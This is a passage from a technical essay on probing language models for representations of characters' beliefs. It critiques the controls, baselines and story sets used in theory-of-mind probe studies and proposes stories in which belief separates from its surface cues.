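Bortoletto and colleagues changed the prompt in four ways. Two of the changes, the random tokens and the unrelated statement, lowered accuracy on the protagonist label. The other two were meant to help. One put "In the end" before the statement to make clear that it was about the end of the story. The other stated Noor's initial belief outright ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk") before the coworker swapped the milk.

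Stating the initial belief did raise accuracy on the protagonist label. "In the end" did not, and accuracy with it was generally lower than with the original prompt. One reason may be that the phrase could help with only half of the stories. Noor's belief changes during the story only if she sees the swap. If she misses it, she believes in the oat milk from beginning to end. (The paper's own illustration has her believing in almond milk after missing the swap, which is a slip.)

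Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that models represent other people's beliefs in a brittle way. Random tokens are poor evidence that the probes were reading surface cues, because they leave every cue in place. The story still contains "does not see" and still names almond milk last, so a probe that relied on those words should have held up at least as well as one that relied on Noor's belief. Similarly, the oracle label's robustness doesn't show that the model understands the story, because a probe that detected the last milk named would be robust too.

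A drop in accuracy could also come from the probe itself. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the original prompts and then applies it to prompts with random tokens, and the tokens shift every activation vector by the same amount δ. The probe's score becomes

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

All scores move by the same amount, w·δ. The texts keep their ranking, but many may end up on the wrong side of the threshold, so accuracy can fall even though the model represents Noor's belief as clearly as before. Adjusting *b* would restore the accuracy. If the researcher instead trains a new probe for each kind of prompt, such a shift can't explain a drop in accuracy, and the drop means that the label has become harder to read at that token. Bortoletto and colleagues do not say which they did.

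The position of the unrelated statement is also a problem. In their example it comes after the statement about Noor, so the last token, where the probe reads, belongs to a sentence about a water valve. There is no particular reason to expect the model to carry information about Noor's belief forward to that token. Accuracy may have fallen only because the information stayed at the earlier statement, which a probe placed there could test.

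The improvement from stating the initial belief is also ambiguous. Stating it may help the model keep track of what Noor believes, but it also makes the oat-milk statement very easy to recognise, because the statement now repeats a sentence from the story almost word for word. Recognition alone would score only 50%, since Noor accepts the repeated statement in one version and rejects it in the other. Combined with "does not see", however, it gives the right answer every time.

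To test whether a probe depends on a surface cue, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the belief the same. For example, they could write "Noor had her back to the counter", or mention the oat milk after the almond milk. In one of their interventions, Steele and colleagues changed the verb from "believes" to "reckons". The random tokens instead kept the cues and disturbed everything around them.

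### Classifiers that see only the text

Another way to look for surface cues is to measure how well a classifier does without the language model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes for unsafe requests, describes a typical version. Each prompt is represented as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is how often that word occurs in the prompt, with less weight for words that occur in most prompts (TF-IDF). A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. This classifier differs from a probe only in taking these numbers as input instead of the model's activations.

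*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. It measures what the probe adds by subtracting the accuracy of the stronger baseline from the probe's best accuracy across layers. One weakness is that the best of many layers will owe some of its accuracy to chance, whereas a text classifier has no layers to choose from.

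How much better a probe does than word counts varies greatly with the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), sentiment classifiers scored 0.97 using activations and 0.83 using word counts. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that uses word counts misses that "not bad" is praise. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a much smaller advantage for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Word counts reached 0.97 and 0.91 on two sets of responses from Gemma-3-12B, and the probes beat them by only 0.01 to 0.03. In Llama-3.1-8B the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08. Most of what the sycophancy probes detected was evidently visible in the wording.

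For the protagonist label, it is possible to work out in advance how a word-count classifier must behave. The deduction that follows uses plain counts. Noor's four texts combine two versions of the story with two statements, and each part adds its own words to the total. The classifier's score *z* is a weighted sum of the counts plus a constant, so

z(sees, almond) + z(misses, oat) = z(sees, oat) + z(misses, almond)

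A linear probe that reads access and truth separately obeys the same equation, so its 75% ceiling applies here too.

It can also do much worse than guessing. Suppose three of Noor's texts are in the training set and the classifier fits all three. The equation then forces it to get the fourth wrong, whichever one that is. For example, if it has learned that Noor accepts "almond" when she sees the swap, rejects "oat" when she sees it, and rejects "almond" when she misses it, then

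z(misses, oat) = z(sees, oat) + z(misses, almond) − z(sees, almond)

is a negative number plus a negative number minus a positive one. The classifier concludes that Noor rejects "oat", which is what she believes. This could also explain the below-chance scores of Bortoletto and colleagues' probes in the early layers, where activations may still be close to a sum of separate contributions from the words. A random split can therefore make the baseline absurdly easy to beat, unless all versions of a story stay on the same side.

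A belief probe that beats word counts on a fair split has therefore detected more than a sum of separate words such as "not", "almond" and "oat". But it may still be using the rule that combines "doesn't see" with which milk was named first or last. A text classifier could use that rule too, with one extra feature that equals 1 when the text contains "not" and the statement names the first milk mentioned, or when the text lacks "not" and the statement names the last. This classifier would score 100% on stories like Noor's, so no probe could beat it. On stories that balance the order of mention, the same feature would score 50%, so a probe with high accuracy could not be relying on this rule alone.

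The text classifier shouldn't be too strong. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks, and a strong enough classifier could match any probe. The comparison is informative only because word counts are a crude summary of the text. It shows that the model has done some interpretation, but not that the result is a belief.

Another baseline, closer to the model, replaces its activations with fixed word vectors that ignore context. *Probing Across Time* (2021), a study of what the language model RoBERTa learns during training, used both such vectors and random ones. For Noor's texts, the vector of the last word alone would be useless, because all four end with "milk". Averaging the vectors of all the words would use the whole text, but the average is just a weighted sum of word counts divided by the text's length, which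 differs only slightly among the four texts. It would therefore offer little beyond the word-count classifier.

The other is to probe a copy of the model with random weights. Such probes do surprisingly well on some linguistic tasks, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) points out, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes for grammatical features on random models did clearly better than guessing the most common label, but far worse than probes on trained models. The probes on random models may have recognised little more than which words were present.

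For belief, a network with random weights is a more demanding baseline than a list of word counts, because it can combine "not" with "oat" by accident. If a probe reached 78% on a trained model and about 50% on the same network with random weights, the model would have to have learned to combine the words during training. Bortoletto and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a text-only one, so their experiments don't show how much of the probes' accuracy on the protagonist's beliefs depends on what the models learned.

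## Control tasks and selectivity tests

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows what the network has learned, but the probe is trained too. It fits thousands of weights to its training examples, and some of its accuracy may come from that fitting rather than from anything the model computed. Control tasks are meant to measure this contribution by training the probe on labels that no language model could have encoded in advance.

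### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
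3. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this from the probe's accuracy on the real tags:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random tags follow no rule of grammar. The probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, so it does no better than chance on words that did not occur in training.

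On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second probe could memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech than the linear probe's 97.2%. Shrinking the second probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

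The less selective probe also often mistagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected "is a name" and "looks plural" separately and combined the two itself. A belief probe could do the same, because the protagonist label combines what Noor saw with what is true. A linear probe can't compute that combination from its two parts, which is a good reason to use one.

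### What selectivity measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, rather than restrict themselves to simple ones. Activations can't contain more information about a label than the text they come from, and if every sentence produces different activations, they contain exactly as much. On this view, extracting the label from the activations is no different from learning the task.

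They also object to the control task. It makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes language interesting. Its ideal solution is a lookup table, which needs no trained weights. Selecting probes for low control accuracy also favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language.

The argument about information is correct, but it makes the question about belief trivial. If activations contain what Noor saw and what is true, then by this measure they contain her belief, and so does the text of the story. We want to know whether the model has already computed her belief or the probe computes it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this question, which they call "ease of extraction", and recommend that future work define it more rigorously.

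Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the language model as well as the probe's ability to memorise. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained probes on random tags, using activations from GPT-2 and from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. With the random weights, control accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers. It fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for their own method, which trains a prefix that makes the language model itself output the label.

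Control accuracy evidently also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang had already used this to compare ELMo's layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, so a higher value in one model than in another doesn't by itself mean that the first model represents the label better.

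### Shuffled belief labels

Bortoletto and colleagues cite this work for their own control, but they shuffled the protagonist labels at random across texts, then trained and tested probes on the shuffled labels. These probes scored at chance. Probes for the real labels did much better in the Llama-2 models, which the researchers count as selectivity, but accuracy in Pythia was too low to show any. They conclude that the models' representations of belief are structured and "not mere by-products of spurious correlations".

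In the original control, the randomness is by word. A word that occurs in both training and test sentences has the same random tag in both, so memorising it helps on held-out sentences, and this is how control accuracy could reach 93%. Shuffling by text removes everything that connects the training labels with the test labels. If ỹ is the shuffled label of a held-out text with activations *x*, and half of all labels are 1, then

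P(ỹ = 1 | x) ≈ 1/2

for every *x*. Any probe should therefore score about 50%, whether it is a lookup table or a large neural network. Hewitt and Liang draw the same distinction. They designed their control tasks to have strong structure of a non-linguistic kind, whereas labels drawn separately for each example have none.

The shuffled control is still worth running, because a score well above 50% would reveal a mistake, such as testing on the training texts. It also confirms that the accuracy on real labels doesn't come from memorising individual texts. But unlike the original control, it can't show how good the probe is at memorising.

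Shuffling the labels also cannot rule out confounds, because it breaks the label's link to Noor's belief along with its links to what she saw, what is in the pitcher, the word "not" and the last milk mentioned. The table gives the expected scores of several imaginary probes on stories like Noor's, assuming that all versions of a story are on the same side of the train/test split.

| What the probe relies on | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Selectivity |
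|---|---|---|---|
| Noor's belief | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Whether what she saw and the truth of the statement match | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| "Not" combined with which milk came last | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| What she saw and what is true, added up | at most 75% | 50% | at most 25 |
| Memorised training texts | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Selectivity is identical in the first three rows and different in the last. The results therefore support the claim that the probes found something "structured", a regularity that holds across many texts, but not the claim that it is "not spurious". A spurious correlation is normally a real regularity in the data that isn't the one the researcher meant, and shuffling destroys both the intended regularity and the spurious one.

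When a model reasons step by step, researchers sometimes train a probe to read its final answer from an early step, and take success as a sign that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, suspected that such probes may instead read the words the model is about to write. In Qwen3.5-4B, their probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time, about chance, when it read the activations sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer, and 85.7% of the time when it read them one token before.

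They then took the points just before the model named a wrong candidate and trained two probes on the same activations. One predicted the candidate the model would name next and was right 96.6% of the time (guessing gives 23.4%). The other predicted the final answer and was right 22.1% of the time (guessing gives 18.6%). With shuffled labels, accuracy on the next candidate fell to 14.4%, which confirmed that the first probe had found a real signal. The second probe's low accuracy showed that this signal was the next word and not the model's decision.

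To check that the second probe was not simply too weak, Han and colleagues also added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. The probe could detect this signal at a tenth of full strength. The pattern did not hold in a different model, with different questions and a different kind of probe, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

Their method works because the next candidate and the final answer often differ. A researcher studying belief could likewise train probes for belief and for its confounds on the same activations, but this requires stories in which belief and the confounds differ.

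### Principal components

The second control in the study by Bortoletto and colleagues reduces the number of weights in the probe. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most from text to text, without using any labels. A probe that receives only a text's position along the top *k* directions has *k* weights, instead of the 4,096 to 8,192 it needs for the full activations of the Llama-2 models.

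The researchers tried 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 components and found that a small number generally preserved most of the accuracy. With 100 and 1,000 components, probes for shuffled labels again scored at chance. The researchers infer that belief occupies a low-dimensional part of the activation space.

This is useful evidence that the probes weren't exploiting noise spread across thousands of dimensions. However, principal component analysis keeps whatever varies most, and a surface cue can vary a lot. In the film-review experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, a random "Banana" or "Shed" was prominent enough that unsupervised probes learned to detect it. A low-dimensional representation of "the text contains 'not' and the statement names the first milk" would pass this control as easily as a low-dimensional representation of belief.

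### Information beyond the cues

A better control would keep the cues and randomise only their connection with the label. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, so for Noor's stories one could give a random label to each combination of cues. There are four combinations of what she saw and whether the statement is true, and six ways to give exactly two of them the label 1. Four of these six labellings reproduce a single cue or its opposite, which is an easier task than the real one. The other two are the protagonist label and its opposite. So no arbitrary task that uses the same cues is as hard as the real task.

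Let *B* be whether Noor believes the statement, *X* the model's activations and *C* the cues. A belief probe needs the information measured by I(B; X | C), the number of bits the activations provide about her belief to someone who already knows the cues.

Pimentel and colleagues estimated a quantity of this form, which they call the gain, for parts of speech. Their control gave each word the same vector in every sentence. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the language model BERT's activations supplied only 0.16 bits more than the control vectors did. In six of their eleven languages, the estimated gain was zero or slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates reflect the difficulty of estimating it from limited data.

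For BigToM, I(B; X | C) is zero and doesn't need to be estimated, because what Noor saw and whether the statement is true together determine whether she believes it. The same reasoning applied earlier to a probe's output. The result holds for every layer, model and kind of probe.

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), which introduced the BigToM data set, describes a causal template for stories, with slots for a character's desire, percept and belief. The two versions of a story differ only in whether the character perceives the event that changes the situation, and the paper treats the inference as P(Belief | Percept). Changing only one thing makes the design well suited to testing answers, but it also means that belief never varies independently of perception.

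The quantity can be above zero because *C* consists of just two yes-or-no facts, and most stories about people's beliefs can't be reduced to two such facts. In the version with a third kind of milk, for example, these facts don't determine what Noor believes, although the text does. If *C* were the whole text, the quantity would be zero for any data set, because a reader can work out the belief from the text and the activations would add nothing.

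No analysis of probe accuracy on BigToM can distinguish a representation of belief from a combination of the cues. Models may still have representations of belief, and the probes of Zhu and colleagues may have found them.

### Conditional probing

Accuracy on BigToM can still show whether a model has combined the cues in a form that a simple probe can read. Researchers often test this by subtracting a baseline's accuracy from the probe's, but the difference can mislead. If a classifier using only the cues and a probe are each correct on 75% of the texts but fail on different ones, the difference is zero even though the activations supply information that the cues lack.

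Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both classifiers:

conditional performance = Perf([C; x]) − Perf([C; 0])

The first classifier receives the cues and the activations, while the second receives the cues and a row of zeros in place of the activations. The difference in their performance shows how much the activations add to the cues.

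This changed some conclusions about parts of speech. The ordinary comparison suggested that RoBERTa loses information about them in its later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that the loss was limited to information that a word's fixed vector already supplies, and that the rest remained available much deeper into the network. In ELMo, the first layer's advantage over the second on a coarse set of tags shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

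They measure *usable* information, which is the information that a chosen kind of probe can exploit. The choice makes a large difference for Noor's four texts. Let the cues be *s* (she saw the swap) and *t* (the statement is true), and let both classifiers be logistic regressions. Because the four texts are symmetrical, a classifier given only the cues minimizes its cross-entropy loss by predicting 0.5 for every text, which gives a loss of one bit per label. If the activations contain a readable version of the protagonist label, adding them brings the loss close to zero. The conditional usable information is then almost one bit, although I(B; X | C) is zero.

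There is no contradiction, because a logistic regression can't combine *s* and *t* in the required way, and the extra bit measures what it gains from the model having already combined them. If the researcher adds the product *s·t* as a third cue, the cues alone are enough and the activations add nothing, whatever they contain. A positive result on BigToM would therefore show that the model has combined the two facts, but not whether the combination represents what Noor believes.

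### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort a probe needed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* measures this effort by treating probing as data compression. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the activations, the fewer bits she needs.

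In the simpler of the paper's two versions, Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression. She and Bob each train the same probe on it and use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels of the next one. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples produces a short code. One that reaches the same accuracy only after seeing most of the data produces a long one.

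On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On ELMo's input layer, which has a fixed vector for each word, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was much greater (302 kilobits against 173). The random tags had the greater description length on this layer with all ten probe designs tested, although some of the designs were more accurate on them.

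This measure has the same limitation as selectivity when applied to belief. Shuffled labels can't be compressed, so a thousand of them need about a thousand bits. Real labels should need fewer, but they would also need fewer if the activations carried only a combination of cues.

Code length would be more useful for comparing labels on the same activations. One could compare the code length for the protagonist label with those for arbitrary combinations of features, such as whether "Noor saw the swap" and "the statement has an even number of words" are both true or both false. In Newgas's simplified network, reading out an accidental combination took larger weights than reading out an original feature, so a probe might also need more examples to learn such a combination. If the protagonist label had a much shorter code than arbitrary combinations of equally readable features, the language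 model's training would probably have favoured that relation in particular. This would be better evidence for the belief interpretation than another accuracy figure, though still indirect.

### Keeping versions of a story together

All of these measures depend on the split between training and test texts. If versions of one story end up in both sets, a probe can match a test text to the versions it was trained on. Jamali and colleagues avoided this by keeping each pair of texts in the same set.

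The effect on accuracy depends on whether the relatives share a label. Suppose that a probe simply copies the label of a relative for a share *r* of the test texts, that the copied label is correct in a share *g* of these, and that the probe's accuracy on the remaining texts is *a*. Then

accuracy = r·g + (1 − r)·a

When *r* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.6, accuracy is 72% if the relatives always have the same label. This would happen in a data set with several paraphrases of each version, since all the paraphrases of "Noor misses the swap" have the same labels. Accuracy is 42% if the relatives always have the opposite label, as in BigToM.

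Each of Noor's texts has two close relatives, one with the other version of the story and one with the other statement, and both have the opposite protagonist label. If a random 80% of the texts go into the training set, a test text will have at least one relative there about 96% of the time. A probe that only copied the label of the closest relative would therefore be wrong about almost every test text.

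Such copying probably explains the below-chance scores that Bortoletto and colleagues found in early layers. They instead blame overfitting, and suggest that early layers create spurious features by mixing the representations of individual words. They expect choosing the length of training separately for each probe would flatten the dip, but they decided this would take too much compute.

Their shuffled control is evidence that overfitting to noise does not fully explain the below-chance accuracy. The probes for shuffled labels had as many weights and could overfit as easily, yet the researchers report that these probes consistently scored at chance. Shuffling removes the rule that close relatives have opposite labels. If relatives ended up on both sides of the split, this rule would explain why only the probes for real labels fell below 50%.

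A different shuffle could test this explanation. For each story, a coin toss would decide whether to keep or reverse the protagonist labels of all its texts. Close relatives would still have opposite labels, but no rule that holds across stories would predict the label. If copying from relatives causes the dip, early-layer probes should also fall below 50% on these labels when the split is random, and return to about 50% when the split keeps all versions of a story together.

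Grouping also affects how certain the results are. BigToM has 200 story templates, so a probe's test set can't contain more than 200 independent stories, however many texts each one yields. Zhu and colleagues report a narrow confidence interval for their best head, but it describes how much accuracy varies between splits, not between sets of stories. In the worst case, where a probe is either right or wrong about all the texts of a story, an accuracy of 78% over 200 stories has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the head's lead over the 75% baseline. The head's separate scores on true-belief and false-belief texts are much more reliable evidence that it carries more than the two cues separately.

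## Stories in which belief comes apart from its cues

In BigToM, what Noor saw and what is true in the story together determine what she believes, so a probe's accuracy on those stories can't show whether it reads her belief or the other two. A data set of different stories can rule out a cue as the explanation of a probe's success if it meets two conditions. It needs stories in which the belief changes while the cue stays fixed, because otherwise a probe that reads only the cue can be right every time. It also needs stories in which the cue changes while the belief stays fixed, to test whether the probe wrongly responds to the cue.

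The rule also applies to combinations of cues, and BigToM does not satisfy it for access and truth together. Whether Noor accepts a statement varies when only her access is fixed and when only the truth of the statement is fixed, but never when both are fixed.

### Six stories about a marble

The following example is illustrative, and nobody seems to have published it as a data set. Sally puts a marble in a basket near a box. She trusts Ben.

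- A: Anne moves the marble to the box while Sally watches.
- B: Anne moves the marble to the box while Sally is out.
- C: Anne moves the marble to the box while Sally is out, and Ben truthfully tells Sally about it.
- D: While Sally is out, Anne moves the marble to the box and then puts it back.
- E: Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box and then goes out. Ben falsely tells her that Anne has put it back.
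- F: Nobody touches the marble, but Ben tells Sally that Anne has moved it to the box.

| Story | Where the marble is | Did Sally see it move? | Where Ben says it is | Where Sally believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | yes | – | box |
| B | box | no | – | basket |
| C | box | no | box | box |
| D | basket | no | – | basket |
| E | box | yes | basket | basket |
| F | basket | no | box | box |

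Several simple rules can now compete with belief.

| Rule for answering | Right on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the facts | A, C, D | 3 of 6 |
| If Sally saw the move, the new place; otherwise the old one | A, B, D | 3 of 6 |
| The last place mentioned | A, C, D, E, F | 5 of 6 |
| If Ben reports anything, the box; otherwise the basket | B, C, D, F | 4 of 6 |
| The place Ben names; if he says nothing, the facts | A, C, D, E, F | 5 of 6 |

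Combining the facts with access no longer helps. Stories A and E agree on where the marble is and on whether Sally saw it move, but her belief differs. The same is true of B and C, and of D and F. Any rule that uses only those two cues has to give the same answer to both stories in a pair, so it gets exactly one of them wrong and scores 3 of 6. If a researcher pairs each story with the statements "The marble is in the box" and "The marble is in the basket", as Zhu and colleagues did with the milk, a probe that reads only access and truth will score 50%. This holds even for a neural network, which could reach 100% with the same two facts on Noor's stories. In the earlier notation,

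H(Y | s, t) = 1 bit

instead of 0, so there is now something for a belief probe to add.

Order of mention still needs to be controlled for, because the last place mentioned matches the belief in every story but B. Adding a closing sentence that names either place at random, such as "The basket is made of willow" or "The box has a brass lid", would make the last place mentioned right only half the time. But a model could ignore that sentence and track the last place where an event or report puts the marble, which is still right in five of the six stories. A seventh story, in which Sally watches the marble go into the box and Anne moves it back to the basket after Sally has left, would add another counterexample, because Sally believes the marble is in the box while the last event puts it in the basket.

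Researchers should again report accuracy for each story separately, since a probe that fails on B every time would still average 83%.

### Reports as a new cue

Ben's reports break the link between seeing and believing, but they are themselves a cue. Let *s* be 1 if Sally saw the marble move and 0 if she didn't. Let *R* be 1 if Ben says the marble is in the box, −1 if he says it is in the basket, and 0 if he says nothing. The score

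s + 2R − 0.5

is positive for A, C and F and negative for the other three. A linear probe for "Sally believes the marble is in the box" could therefore get all six stories right by adding up what she saw and what Ben said. (With the paired statements it would also have to relate this sum to the place named in the statement, which a linear probe can't do unless the model already has.)

The rule for excluding cues applies here too. If Sally doesn't hear the report, or knows that Ben is joking, her belief stays the same although the text contains the same words. Researchers can keep adding such cases, but they could reasonably stop once a probe accounted for what Sally saw, what she heard and whom she trusted. Such a probe would track what she has reason to believe, and it would be hard to say what more it would need to count as tracking her belief.

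Reports are worth the trouble because people also form beliefs from what others tell them. *OmniToM* labels the beliefs in 895 stories by their source, and the sources include testimony as well as perception, memory and inference. A probe that worked only when characters saw things for themselves would miss the beliefs they get from testimony.

### What existing story sets separate

Stories rarely separate belief from the facts unless someone designs them to. For *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 random stories in which two to four people enter and leave rooms and move objects. In at least 78% of the stories, every question about one person's belief, or about one person's view of another's belief, had the same answer whoever the question was about.

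ToMi, the plain collection in which Owen moves a belt, uses the same three actions of entering, leaving and moving an object. According to *Jev-ToM* (2026), an evaluation of decision models, ToMi controls for answer patterns that models could exploit in earlier datasets. But no character in ToMi tells another anything, so its stories about a single belief are versions of A and B. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a record of who perceived each event. A researcher could use this record to train probes for access and belief on the same texts, but access and belief still wouldn't vary independently.

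ToMi's questions about what one person thinks another believes can often be answered from the same event as questions about what the other person believes. You et al. counted how many separate events a reader needs to answer these questions, and found that only 36.2% of the 1,998 need two. For example, if Amy and Ben watched together as an object was moved for the last time, that event settles both what Ben believes and what Amy thinks he believes.

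The BigToM stories read more naturally, but they are also versions of A and B. A model gets credit for a false-belief story only if it also solves the true-belief version. This rule excludes a model that always names the original state, but not one that combines the character's perceptual access with the facts. One BigToM task removes the words about seeing and describes what the character does next. On this task, people were right only 82% of the time when the belief was true and 72% when it was false. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* attributes these errors to real uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change. Removing an obvious cue can therefore make the correct label less certain.

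The 192 passages used by Trott and colleagues have the best control of order, but access and belief still change together in them.

The coloured-cup templates of Steele and colleagues go further, because the items with stated beliefs separate belief from access. But the interventions use 72 to 96 held-out items, built from a few names, objects and colours, and Steele and colleagues call the small range of templates a limitation.

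CausalToM, which Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, built for tracing a model's computations, has a different gap. Two characters each fill a container with a drink, and a sentence may add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. The model then says what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown". The stories come in pairs for comparison, and a pair can differ in several ways at once. In one kind, the second story swaps the order of the characters and containers and names new drinks. But each container is filled only once, so nobody in the basic stories is ever wrong. Giving the facts when the character has access and "unknown" otherwise is always correct. CausalToM can show how a model connects a character with a drink, but a probe trained on it would never have to tell a false belief from ignorance.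 (Prakash and colleagues also checked their account on BigToM.)

Ullman's alterations to the standard stories come closer to C. A transparent container lets a character know the contents without having been there, and a trusted friend can correct a misleading label. Both changes turn a false belief into a true one, so a respondent who always reported the facts would pass. The altered stories are therefore informative only alongside the originals, which such a respondent would fail.

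de Haan and colleagues wrote two new versions of each of seven alterations, or 14 items in all. The recent models mostly handled trusted testimony well, but one of DeepSeek R1's answers shows how a familiar story can override it. A friend has told Jake, a shoe enthusiast, that a shoe box holds toys, and Jake believes him. R1 repeatedly noted this in its reasoning, then concluded that Jake would be delighted to find the box because the label says "nike shoes".

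### ExploreToM and the 9% figure

Sclar and colleagues' own set, ExploreToM, covers more of the six story types than any of these. A program tracks the world and each character's beliefs as characters enter, leave, move or alter objects, and talk. A character may also watch an event in secret or be too distracted by a phone to notice it. Distraction is useful because it lets a character be in the room without seeing what happens there. The program can produce stories of types A to D but not E or F because, as described, it allows only reports of changes that really happened.

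ExploreToM is best known for GPT-4o's score of 9%, which dates from December 2024, though later papers usually cite it as a 2025 result. That was GPT-4o's score on the worst of 18 combinations of allowed actions, in which objects moved between rooms as well as containers. On the best, in which people had private conversations, it scored 77%. For each combination, the program built 90 stories step by step, choosing continuations that GPT-4o answered badly, so the stories aren't a fair sample. On 1,000 questions drawn at random from these stories, GPT-4o scored 61%.

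Many of these errors did not involve differences in belief either. GPT-4o scored 58% on questions where the answer depended on whose belief was at issue, but only 37% on questions where everyone in the story would give the same answer. The stories were evidently hard mostly because the model had to keep track of the objects and people.

Newer models such as GPT-5 and GPT-6 Sol are much better at stories about what one person believes, but we can't infer their ExploreToM scores from their results on other sets. A fair comparison would require a new search for stories that are hard for each model, and such a search could produce a low score even for a very good one. For the study of probes, the 9% matters less than the program, which could generate large numbers of stories of types A to D.

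HopToM, a benchmark by You et al., comes closest to a set that includes false information. Its ten story designs, which include deception, misperception and delayed news, yield 100 interactions, each told once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. You et al. used it to test answers and study errors in nested reasoning, not to train belief probes.

### Seen and unseen events in a grid world

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, take a more systematic approach with models that process images. In their game, Relay Chain, two agents each hold a lever that opens a gate, and a third has to pass through both gates. Each of the 444 scenarios has two layouts, making 888 cases. Both layouts have the same sequence of events, but the agent in question is close enough to see what happens at the gate in one and too far away in the other. In some scenarios, the event never happens.

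This gives four combinations of whether the event happened and whether the agent had a view of it. The belief question is whether the agent saw the event:

| | Agent has a view | Agent has no view |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | yes | no |
| Event doesn't happen | no | no |

A model that ignores the agent and reports whether the event happened is right in three of the four cells. All four models showed this pattern, answering the belief question correctly in 79% to 100% of cases when the agent could see and in 2% to 31% when it couldn't. Without the scenarios in which nothing happens, this pattern would have been harder to distinguish from a bias toward one answer.

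Linear probes did better, with 78% to 94% accuracy, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the agent's belief. But their label is explicitly about seeing. In this game, nobody can tell an agent about the event, so the agents who have reason to believe it happened are exactly those who saw it. Relay Chain therefore separates belief from the facts and from having a view, but not from having seen the event.

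This affects how to read the paper's main result. Majumdar and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction and back. For the first lever-holder, this changed 15% to 41% of answers about belief but at most 6% of answers about what the agent should do. They call this a routing failure, meaning that the models represent the belief but don't use it to choose an action. Twelve different prompts didn't fix the failure, and the same kind of push did change answers to unrelated questions about images. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a direction for "saw the event" has little influence on the recommended action. The models also tended to recommend the same action to a given agent in every situation, so they may not have understood what the game required.

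| Story set | Size | Counterparts among A–F | What else varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 second-order questions in You's audit | A, B | depth of nesting |
| BigToM | 200 templates | A, B | seeing or acting as the clue |
| Counterbalanced passages | 192, from 12 scenarios | A, B | order of mention, verb |
| Coloured cups | 200 items per open model in the main test | A, B | order of mention, stated or derived belief |
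| CausalToM | 80 items per experiment | none | character, object, visibility |
| Ullman-style alterations | 14 items in de Haan's version | C | transparency, labels |
| ExploreToM | 1,620 stories per model | A, B, C, D | secret watching, distraction |
| Relay Chain | 444 scenarios, 888 cases | A, B | whether the event happens |

No set in the table has a counterpart to E or F, the two stories in which a character believes something false because someone said it.

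### The transfer test

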